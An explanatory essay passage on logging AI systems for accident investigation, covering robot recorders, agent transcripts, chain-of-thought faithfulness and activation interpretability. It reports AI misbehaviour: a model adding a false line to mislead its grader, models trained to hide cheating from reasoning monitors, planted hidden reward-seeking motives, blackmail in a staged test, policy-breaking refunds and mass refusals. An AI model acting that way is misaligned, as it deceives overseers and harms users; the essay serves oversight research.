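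The investigators could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that he had not. But an unplanned fault had kept the muscle signals out of the log, so they had little confidence in that conclusion. They also found the data hard to interpret and had no exoskeleton expert on the team. Afterwards they thought they should have read the log before interviewing witnesses, so that they could ask better questions. They warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading, since it records only part of what happened.

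These exercises are encouraging, but they are weak evidence for how much the recorder contributes. None of the published accounts describes a second team investigating the same accident without the log. The investigators also never had to explain the hardest kind of fault, a wrong decision by a learned network, because Pepper followed a predefined program, the dog had a virus and the exoskeleton lost power.

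The standard seems to have made little progress since. Winfield promised further versions in 2022, but none appears to have followed. The team presented its accident investigations at a Paris conference in February 2025 (Winfield, 2025, *Paris conference on Safe and Ethical AI*). There is no sign of a new staged accident in 2025 or 2026.

### A fall that the robot misclassified

The 2020 paper illustrates its method with a fictional woman, Rose, who falls at home and whose care robot fails to raise the alarm. In the original story, investigators find a lost connection and faulty sensor data in the log, and suspect that a cleaner's disinfectant has damaged the sensors. If instead the equipment worked perfectly and a neural network decided from the camera picture whether someone had fallen, the log might look like this:

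| Time | What the recorder stored | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 15:04:08 | touch sensors | no contact |
| 15:04:10 | camera picture | Rose on the floor, her legs hidden by a chair |
| 15:04:11 | decision and reason | 0031, person resting |
| 15:04:12 | wheel motors | robot drives to the living room |
| 15:04:12 | WiFi | connected, good signal |

The family can answer most of their questions from this record. If the earlier entries also show no contact, the robot probably did not knock Rose over. Its camera was working and she was in view. It could have called for help, but it drove away because its software had classified her as resting. The investigators can rule out the battery, the connection and the motors, and concentrate on the classification.

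They still do not know why the network made that mistake. The chair may have hidden too much of her body. The developers may have trained the network on pictures of falls in the middle of empty rooms, or included too many pictures of people exercising on the floor. Each explanation needs a different repair. The "reason" in the log doesn't show which one is right, because "person resting" is only the network's output in words. If a hand-written rule had made the decision, the log could have recorded the condition that triggered it, as it did for the obstacle-avoiding robot.

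The investigators also can't be sure they can reproduce the decision. The recorder saves a compressed picture every ten seconds, and the network may have used a different one. If the manufacturer has updated the software since the accident, the log may not show which version was running.

Comparing many cases would help, as it did with the bank's refusals. If 40 out of 50 missed falls involved people partly hidden by furniture, engineers would have a good idea what to test. But they would need recorders on most of the robots, and someone would have to copy the data before the software overwrote it.

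### A modest record on every robot

The best reply to people who want a fuller record is that a simple log every manufacturer can afford may do more good than a complete one that nobody installs. The draft standard is free to use and needs little storage, and because the recorder is passive, engineers have little reason to fear that it will interfere with the robot. Flight recorders also started with a short list of values, which grew to more than 1,000. If aviation had waited for the full list, investigators would have had no recordings from crashes in the meantime.

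Many robot accidents also have ordinary causes. The 2020 paper cites a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with industrial robots and similar machines between 1989 and 2006. Only about a fifth happened during undisturbed automatic operation, and many happened while people were dealing with a malfunction. Investigators could explain a good number of these from a log of movements and commands, together with witness accounts. But the figures come from factories, mostly before learned networks were common in robots, so they are weak evidence of how often a care robot will misclassify what it sees.

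The reply also depends on what "modest" means. Under the draft, a manufacturer could comply by installing a recorder that logs only times, record sizes and checksums. An investigator could learn almost nothing about Rose's fall from that log. For the simple log to be useful, a standard would need to require it to include the decision, the sensor data behind it and the software version.

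## The view that an agent's whole run and written reasoning should be kept

People who want to keep an agent's whole transcript argue that its mistakes often begin in steps where it only reads or writes text. An agent handling a mortgage application may take hundreds of steps between opening the file and refusing the loan, and many of them are of this kind. By contrast, a wheeled robot makes few decisions when it turns left, and a log of its sensors and motors covers most of them.

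### A refusal that began with an old policy

Suppose Clara applies for a mortgage after eight months in her job. The bank's agent plans to look up the lending policy and then ask her employer whether her contract is permanent. It searches the policy library and opens a 2023 policy that requires every applicant to have a full year in their job. The bank replaced that policy in 2025 and now accepts six months with a permanent contract. After reading the old version, the agent writes that the contract makes no difference, drops its plan to contact the employer and refuses the loan.

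A log of inputs and actions would contain Clara's application, a search of the policy library and a refusal. An engineer would find nothing unusual in it. If "input" were defined broadly, the log might also include the old policy. But it could not show that the agent had planned to send the employer a request, because the agent abandoned that plan and mentioned it only in its written reasoning.

The transcript contains the plan, the text of the policy and the sentence where the agent abandoned the plan. The engineer can see from these that the bank should remove old policies from the library. Davis's expert needed similar evidence to find MYCIN's missing rule.

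### What the Singapore guidance asks for

A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, on managing the risks of agents, covers this kind of evidence under auditability. It says that authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards.

Most of the work falls to the agent's developers, who should log its inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. They should also log its reasoning, including how it divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Users should be able to inspect what the agent did on their behalf.

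Deployers, the organisations that put an agent to use, should adapt the logging to their own setting, protect the log and make it tamper-evident. They should set up alerts based on the log, so that staff learn of an incident while they can still respond. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their records consistent.

The companion report treats legibility as a separate principle, because a reviewer may reconstruct every action and still not understand the run. It recommends combining summaries of the agent's plans with the record of its tool calls.

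None of this is binding, and one item, what influenced the agent's decision, is harder to supply than it looks. A developer can log that Clara's agent opened the 2023 policy and what it wrote next, but the transcript contains only the agent's own account of whether the policy influenced the refusal. Google's approach to agent security, which the companion report cites, calls for logging intermediate reasoning only "where feasible".

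### Two formats for the record

AgentTrace, the logging software from AlSayyad and colleagues, gives every entry the same outer fields and adds others depending on the kind of event. An entry for the moment Clara's agent dropped its plan might look like the one below, which follows AgentTrace's fields but uses invented values.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Event ID | 7f3a-09c2 |
| Time (UTC) | 2026-10-12 09:41:07 |
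| Agent | mortgage-assistant |
| Surface | cognitive |
| Level | info |
| Trace ID | run-5512 |
| Span ID | step-038 |
| Model | supplier's model, version 4.2 |
| Tokens | 61 |
| Thought | "Policy requires 12 months in post. Applicant has 8. Contract type makes no difference." |
| Plan | "Skip employer check. Draft refusal." |

The "surface" field gives the kind of event, here written reasoning. All entries from one run share a trace ID. The span ID identifies one operation in that run, so an engineer can place this reasoning after the library search and before the refusal.

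AgentTrace finds the reasoning by looking for the tags or named fields that some models put around it. If a reply has none, the software passes it on unchanged and logs no separate reasoning. The design covers raw prompts and complete replies, but the implementation stores excerpts of the reasoning and summaries of what the tools returned. A bank that wanted the full text of the 2023 policy in its log would have to add it. AlSayyad and colleagues do not report testing whether these records help people find faults.

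The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose has a different purpose, so its fields differ too. Each record names the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, and the model, dataset and deployment concerned. It ends with hashes that link it to the previous record. Some events are human decisions, such as an approval or a waiver allowing a temporary exception to the usual controls. An organisation can add requirements for risky uses, such as a recorded approval before any deployment.

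For individual requests, their software stores hashes of the request and response, with a short preview that it can redact. They prefer such metadata to raw text to protect privacy, and they suggest linking it to fuller logs under stricter access controls. The two formats therefore work well together. Clara's transcript would show that the agent relied on the 2023 policy, and the audit trail could show who approved the version of the library that contained it.

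The bank can fill in the "thought" field only with what its supplier discloses. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what the main providers disclosed in May 2026. OpenAI gave customers a summary of the reasoning and a count of its tokens, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic offered the full text or a summary, though its Fable and Mythos models omitted both by default. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) explains that companies withhold the text because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information. But a bank that keeps only summaries has evidence that the supplier's software has edited.

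### What scores have hidden

The best evidence that transcripts are worth reading comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers give to agents. A program usually marks each attempt as a pass or a failure, so a coding agent that fails because of a typing error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting part of the project.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined 6,390 transcripts from its own cybersecurity tests. Nine models from two developers had each attempted 71 tasks ten times. The researchers read a sample of the failed attempts and used programs to count messages and tool calls across the whole set. They also had a language model search a subset of the transcripts for particular statements, such as refusals to help.

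One model, which the institute calls B4, refused the task in at least 30 per cent of its attempts. It kept entering its apology into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Refusals counted as failures in the scores, so the institute could not say whether B4 was able to solve those tasks. Three other models gave up partway, for instance by asking an absent user for help. Two models that could reason at length before answering hardly did so, although the institute had set their reasoning to "high".

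The researchers only spot-checked the language model's findings, so its error rate is unknown. Checking 90 failed transcripts for one statement cost about £30. Failed attempts tend to be the longest, so the same check on all 6,390 transcripts would cost at most about £2,100. An operator with a million runs a year could probably check only a sample.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* reports an even larger problem in τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent works as an airline's customer service representative. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and has to follow a written policy. The researchers examined the results of 13 models, starting with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. Two language models then read the transcripts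 and judged whether each attempt should have passed, and the researchers checked the suspect tasks by hand.

Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the answer marked as correct contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The rate at which an agent solved a task on all five attempts averaged 20.8 per cent on the full benchmark and 40.0 per cent on the 25 sound tasks.

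Some of that increase comes from the method, because removing tasks that nearly everyone fails raises any average. But the flaws seem real, since another group had already found many of the same ones.

The transcripts also showed a weakness that was not visible in the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant a refund, credit or upgrade that the policy did not allow. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise ratio, but a difference of that size would still matter to an airline choosing between the two.

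One objection is that the language models that read most of these transcripts also make mistakes. *Log analysis is necessary* argues that looking for one kind of behaviour in a text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That is plausible, but the paper still recommends that people check a sample of the models' labels, and it warns against making causal claims without an experiment.

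Neither study depended on the agents' reasoning being faithful. The institute's language model did not read the models' separate reasoning, and the flaws in τ-Bench Airline were found by comparing the policy, the database and the conversation. A transcript can expose an outdated document or a failed tool call even if the chain of thought is unfaithful. An engineer needs a faithful chain of thought when the documents and tools were all in order and the agent still drew the wrong conclusion.

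### Hints that models used without mentioning them

Researchers can test faithfulness by introducing a likely influence on a model's answer and checking whether its chain of thought mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the answers. If a model changed to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had very probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

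These models are from early 2025, but other studies have had similar results. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) describe research in which a hint or bias strongly influenced the answer but the chain of thought rarely mentioned it. They also cite a contrary result from 2025, in which monitors that read the chain of thought very reliably caught models that cheated on programming tasks.

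The hint experiments are a serious warning for Clara's bank. Her transcript contains the sentence "Contract type makes no difference", which an engineer would naturally take as the reason for the refusal. But the transcript might contain the same sentence even if something else in her file had swayed the agent.

### Reasoning that the task requires

Defenders of the transcript reply that the hint experiments used questions that were too easy. A model can settle on an answer to a multiple-choice question before it writes anything, and the text may be a justification made up afterwards. On a hard problem it has to work in the text, much as most people need paper for long division. If it left out a step it needed, it would probably get the answer wrong.

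*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by a large group of researchers from AI companies and other institutions, also distinguishes reasoning that a task requires from reasoning that it does not. Its subtitle describes the chain of thought as a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Monitorability is how accurately someone can predict a given property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating, from what they can observe. This is a less demanding standard than complete faithfulness, because the text can omit a great deal as long as it includes what the reader is looking for.

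Experiments by Bürger and colleagues show that the reply is too simple, although the early evidence supported it. They know of only two earlier experiments in which the reasoning was demonstrably necessary, and in both the monitorability was perfect or nearly perfect.

The researchers gave models difficult problems, such as diagnosing thyroid disease from a patient's details. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct answer without it. Then they removed one detail, like the patient's sex, and measured how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis.

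Suppose a model diagnoses correctly in 60 per cent of runs when it knows the patient's sex and in 48 per cent when it does not. Then the patient's sex must have helped the model in at least 12 of every 60 correct diagnoses it made with that information, or a fifth. If only 1 per cent of the chains of thought behind the correct diagnoses mention this influence, they usually omit it when it was present.

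In the actual experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers that required the reasoning, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24 per cent. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence.

Bürger and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how much reasoning the task needs from how much the factor needs. A model may need to write a great deal to reach a diagnosis, while the patient's sex can change the diagnosis in a single step or slightly bias many steps about other things. They expect the text to be reliable when the factor itself takes many consecutive steps to work through. The earlier successes fit that expectation, but nobody has yet shown how many steps are needed.

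The experiments have limits. They cover four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and use harmless problems as a stand-in for misbehaviour. A language model judged whether each chain of thought mentioned the factor. The method also works only on groups of answers, so an investigator cannot use it to determine whether the patient's sex affected one particular diagnosis.

If the explanation is right, the chain of thought should expose misapplied rules more often than learned misclassifications. An agent applying the bank's rule on self-employed applicants may have to work out how many months a contract has left and check that number against the exception. Because this takes several steps, a mistake has a fair chance of appearing in the text. A learned tendency to treat an umbrella company's payslips as a sign of self-employment could affect the decision in one step and never appear in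 the text.

### Monitorability in the newest models

The reply from necessity also depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and newer models can do more. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a system card, a document that describes a model's capabilities and risks. Davies and Bearman quote the card as saying that the model "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The card also says that the set of tasks Astra can complete with no chain of thought is "greatly expanded".

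Google DeepMind also describes its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, although it considers the chain of thought still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. According to press reports, Astra has a "looped" design that lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it down, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

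The companies had little to gain by admitting a decline, so the direction is believable. Its size is harder to judge, because the figures come mainly from private tests that outsiders cannot easily repeat. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five indicators:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw chain of thought and check relevant details of the model's design
- how easily a person can follow the text
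- how well it scores on tests of faithfulness
- what share of harmful behaviour the monitoring system misses
- how much better a monitor performs with the chain of thought than with the actions alone.

They audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none reported all five, although at least one company had reported each.

The last indicator is the most relevant to whether to keep the reasoning. If a monitor did just as well with a log of actions, an operator would have little reason to store the chain of thought for monitoring. The reasoning still has some use. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents behind the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

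### Training that spoils the record

Developers can also damage the chain of thought by trying to improve it. During training, a model produces many attempts at a task, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose an agent sometimes writes about cheating before it cheats, and a developer subtracts points whenever such a passage appears. The agent can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

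Davies and Bearman warn that penalising models for what they write in their reasoning creates pressure to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behaviour. The developer would then see fewer worrying passages and might conclude that the problem had gone away. This can happen even if the model has no wish to deceive, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well.

A well-meaning bank could cause the same damage. If it asked its supplier to penalise any chain of thought that treated an applicant's sex as relevant, the transcripts would soon look unbiased. The decisions might still depend on the applicant's sex, and the auditors would have lost one of the few places where they could have noticed it.

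To keep the chain of thought useful as evidence, developers would have to leave it out of the scoring during training and judge the agent by what it does. This makes alarming passages harder to deal with, because the developer must find and fix the cause instead of simply training the passage away. Operators cannot tell from a clean transcript whether the supplier trained the model to write one, so they would have to ask, and the supplier would have to tell them.

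## The view that the network's internal activations should be recorded

If an agent's written reasoning can omit the cause of its decision, so can its transcript. People who want operators to record activations argue that the cause must still have passed through the network, so the record should include the computation itself. In the thyroid experiments by Bürger and colleagues, for example, the unmentioned influence of the patient's sex must have been present in the activations.

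*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case from the training of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. An auditor with the transcript could see that the line was false but could only guess whether it was a slip. When the researchers translated the model's activations into words, the translation described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model had written nothing to that effect.

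The argument for recording activations becomes stronger as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra does this. The essay *The Flight Recorder for AI Agents* therefore proposes recording an agent's activations, or a summary of them, alongside its inputs, tool calls and model version.

### What one stored vector contains

The natural place to record is the residual stream, the list of numbers that a language model keeps for each token and updates at every layer. Whatever one layer passes to the next goes through it. A recorder would copy the list after each layer, for every token the model reads or writes. In a network with a width of 8,192, each copy is a vector of 8,192 numbers.

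That vector represents what the network has computed at one token and one depth. After the first layer it contains little more than the identity of the token. By the last layer the model can convert it directly into scores for the next token. The interesting material is in the layers between, where *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found abstract concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These concepts became readable about 38 per cent of the way through the network and were replaced by the upcoming word at about 92 per cent.

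A concept such as "employment" usually corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern across many of the numbers in a vector. One vector combines many such patterns, so an auditor can't look up the concept in it.

Layers also compute numbers that never appear directly in the residual stream, including the attention weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes. An engineer who wanted to know which payslip the network had used would need those too, and they would make the record larger.

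### The size of the record

The storage for one vector per layer is easy to calculate:

bytes per token = layers × width × bytes per number

A network with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, storing each number in 2 bytes, produces 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes of activations per token, or about 1.31 megabytes. A run of 100,000 tokens produces about 131 gigabytes. The text of the same run takes about 0.4 megabytes, at roughly four bytes per token, so the activations take up about 330,000 times as much space.

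A single run of that size fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a bank could easily afford to keep the activations behind one disputed refusal. But it does not know in advance which refusal somebody will dispute, so it would have to keep the activations for every application. At 1,000 applications a day, that is 131 terabytes daily, or about 48 petabytes a year. A bank that rents its model over the internet never receives the activations, so its supplier would have to record them.

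Smaller records are possible. The table gives sizes for the same run of 100,000 tokens, based on 2 bytes for each probe score and 6 bytes for each sparse feature (4 to identify it and 2 for its strength).

| What the recorder keeps | Size |
|---|---|
| Every layer, every token | 131 GB |
| Every layer, 500 tokens around each of four important actions | 2.6 GB |
| One layer, every token | 1.6 GB |
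| 100 sparse features per token, one layer | 60 MB |
| 20 probe scores per token, one layer | 4 MB |
| Text only | 0.4 MB |

### What the cheaper records lose

An operator such as a bank could keep full activations for one run in a hundred. That would be enough to estimate how often the network makes a common mistake, but if an applicant complained, there would be a 99 per cent chance that the bank had kept no activations from her run.

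Sampling tokens within a run has a similar weakness. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the internal activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens in each response, out of thousands. These readings showed the suspicion less often than the model's text did, apparently because the random tokens mostly missed the relevant passage.

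If only one layer is kept, the choice of layer matters. In another of their experiments, on a model with a hidden motive, the motive appeared in readings from just before the middle of the network but not in those from two-thirds of the way through. The later readings did often include the odd habits that the motive produced.

Recording only around important actions seems more sensible, since most of an agent's steps are routine. *The Flight Recorder for AI Agents* sets out four levels of detail, from basic run information to full activations. When a checking program flags a step, such as an attempt to reach sensitive data, the recorder switches to full activations for the next few steps. But the cause of a bad action often comes before the action. The agent that refused Clara's mortgage went wrong when it read an outdated policy, well before it drafted the refusal. An engineer could reduce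 this problem by keeping the activations for the last 5,000 tokens, about 6.6 gigabytes, in temporary memory and saving them if the agent then did something important, though anything earlier would still be lost.

Probe scores and sparse features are summaries of the vectors. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one concept, so stored scores cover only the concepts that somebody chose beforehand. If the bank stored scores for fraud and the applicant's sex, it could not use them to find out how the network treated payslips from umbrella companies. Sparse features cover many more concepts but come from a fixed dictionary. If the dictionary has no entry for the concept that caused the error, the summary will probably omit it. Nobody can recover the exact original vector from the summary.

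### From numbers to words

A probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a vector had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and training had given the probe the weights 1, 0.5 and 2. The sum would be 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, which a standard formula converts into a probability of 0.92 that the concept is present.

Probes take little compute, but they can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues note that a probe may recover information that a model encodes but does not use. For example, engineers could train a probe on files whose employment type a clerk had checked, then run it on the file of Anna, the employee whom the bank's classifier wrongly labelled self-employed. The probe might correctly give "employee", because the vector contains the information from her payslips, even though the network's label was based on the name of the umbrella company.

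A sparse autoencoder can be used without deciding in advance what to look for. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Someone then has to work out what each feature means, usually by looking at the passages where it is most active. Training the dictionary takes a lot of computation, and the dictionary can miss concepts that were rare in the training text.

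Since 2025 researchers have developed several ways of getting words out of activations more directly. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, uses the model's own vocabulary. For each layer, they measured how small changes to the vector there affect the final layer's vectors, both at the same token and at later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gave them one matrix per layer, J. To read a stored vector h, a program computes:

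word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the matrix the model already uses to turn its final vectors into scores for tokens. The norm step rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model output, now or later. Producing the list takes very little computing, but it contains only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader must combine.

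The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produce whole sentences. They start with two copies of the model. One learns to turn a vector into a short text, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt vector resemble the original. The researchers measure success as:

variance explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt vectors ÷ error of always guessing the average vector)

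Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect, but an explanation can score well without being true. The explanations often invent details, such as quotations that do not appear in the conversation, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The researchers trust a broad theme more than a specific detail, especially if the theme recurs over several tokens. Describing each vector also takes about 500 output tokens, so explaining every token of the 100,000-token run at one layer would take 50 million.

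With an activation oracle, an investigator can ask a specific question about a network's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about activation vectors, and these models matched or beat existing methods on auditing tests. But a plausible answer may reflect little of the network's reasoning. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the vector and answer from that text, which makes these tools hard to evaluate. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the question changed the scores by about 10 per cent in either direction.

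### English questions answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a question written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder on five such conversations, each involving a different language. In the Russian one, the autoencoder's explanations referred to Russian well before the model replied, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". It had apparently classified the user as a Russian speaker on very little evidence.

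In all five conversations, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model would eventually use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This helps rule out false alarms, since an autoencoder that named languages at random would have mentioned the others too.

The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is the closest case to the bank's umbrella companies, because engineers traced a learned misclassification, visible in the activations, to the examples that probably caused it. Five conversations are too few to establish how often the method would work, and a bank could not have traced the error to those examples without access to its supplier's training data.

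In another case, Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's result. A user asked it to solve a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The transcript was enough to show the discrepancy, and the explanations suggested that it arose because the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. The researchers checked this with a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, which also showed the earlier answer outweighing the tool's.

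The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A case in the paper by Gurnee and colleagues supports their caution. When a model silently corrected a tool's output, "hiding" appeared in the Jacobian lens before the tool had returned anything. The instructions had described the tool calls as private, which explains the word without any bad intention. An auditor who searched stored activations for suspicious words would need to read the prompt before accusing the model.

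### Hidden aims and false alarms

Researchers can test these methods more strictly on models in which they have planted a fault. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model taught to please the scoring systems used in its training, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim. They applied the lens at the start of the model's replies to ordinary requests, such as "What is 17 times 23?", and looked for "reward" or "bias" among the 25 highest-ranked words. These words appeared consistently across neutral requests, requests that touched on one of the planted habits, and questions about the model itself. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim.

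The researchers also tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared often at the start of its replies and almost never in an untampered version. These results are very good, but the researchers knew what each model was hiding and could choose which words to look for.

An auditor usually doesn't know a model's underlying motive in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI agent the type of model that recommends chocolate and asked it to find the motive without access to the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an autoencoder, and in less than 3 per cent without one. This is an improvement, but an auditor who relied on the method would still miss the motive most of the time.

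False alarms are harder to count when researchers have no independent way of checking what the model suspected. Anthropic's autoencoder gave signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26 per cent of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, and on less than 1 per cent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. It also flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding assistant, and both were discussions about designing tests. The difference between tests and real use is reassuring, but it does not establish that 26 per cent is the right figure for the benchmark.

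Researchers can check whether a pattern affects behaviour by changing it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example in which the model has to state the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the lens partway through the network. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues did the same with suspicion of being tested. In a staged scenario that tempts Claude Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13. A stored vector alone could not have shown this, because the researchers had to run the model again with altered activations.

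Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. Both teams have released code and tools for open models. *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face site, tries to reproduce a small example of the lens on one such model.

### Classifications that happen automatically

The Jacobian lens captures at most a tenth of the variation in a network's activations. The rest matters a great deal for finding learned misclassifications.

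In one experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced the "Spanish" pattern in the lens with "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language it had read, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The network used its classification of the language in all three tasks, but only two depended on the part that the lens can read.

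A bank's network that has processed millions of loan files may classify payslips in the same automatic way. If so, an engineer could apply the lens to Anna's file and find no trace of "self-employed", although that classification decided her case. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a sufficiently practised misbehaviour might also escape the lens. A probe might still detect what the lens misses if somebody thought to train one, and an engineer with the full vectors could do so after the complaint arrived. This is a good reason to store the vectors and not only the words that today's methods extract from them.

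### Asking the model about its own state

It would be much cheaper to record the model's own reports about what is happening inside it, which an operator could log as ordinary text. These reports would be useful only if they depended on the internal state and were not just plausible stories.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether several Claude models could detect a known concept added to their activations. To get the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network and asked whether it detected one. During the trial, Lindsey added the "dust" pattern to the model's activations. The trial counted as a success only if the model reported an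 injected thought before writing the word and named the concept correctly.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. To check whether the injections simply made the model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey also asked it unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The injections did not make it answer yes more often.

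The failures matter for record-keeping. The model often denied detecting anything while its text showed the influence. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm. The prompt also helped the model a great deal. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) prints a version of the full prompt, which tells the model that half the trials will contain an injection, whereas a bank's agent gets no comparable warning before it misclassifies an applicant.

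Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts on a Qwen and a Llama model. Both models detected many injections, with no false alarms in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But they often named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common guess. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also found the effect in several open models, but the results depended heavily on the prompt. In one model, detection rose from 55 per cent to between 79 and 94 per cent when the prompt included a document.

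*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but questions whether this amounts to introspection. A model may just be sensitive to irregularities in its processing and report that something is odd, without representing its own state. The paper cites a Qwen model that detected 95.5 per cent of injections with no false alarms after being trained to detect them, but points out that such training may install a mechanism for that one task.

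For an operator, the philosophical question matters less than the model's errors in naming what happened. A report that something unusual happened could help an engineer choose which runs to examine first, but the engineer could not rely on the model to identify the cause or nature of the event correctly. A learned misclassification may not even seem unusual to the model, because the network makes it every time.

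Gurnee and colleagues found a further limit. They split the pattern for a concept into the part that the Jacobian lens can read, about 6 or 7 per cent of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the readable part often changed the model's report, and put the new concept among its five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. If automatic classifications lie mostly in the remainder, a model asked why it refused Anna may have no access to the reason, even if it answers honestly.

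### Storing what nobody can read yet

Critics of activation recording object that an unreadable record explains nothing. If a bank had given Anna 131 gigabytes of numbers, she would have learned less than from a one-sentence reason. Even an expert with current tools might give her only a list of suggestive words or a partly invented paragraph, and putting such guesses in an official file might make them look more reliable than they are.

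Supporters reply that investigators can reexamine stored activations when better tools exist, but can't recover activations that an operator discarded. The model with the planted motive provides some evidence for this. Gurnee and colleagues also examined it with the logit lens, an older method that applies the model's output matrix directly to the middle layers. The logit lens showed neither "reward" nor "bias" at the positions where the Jacobian lens showed both. An auditor who had saved those vectors and found nothing with the logit lens could later have discovered the hidden aim with the Jacobian lens, without running the model again.

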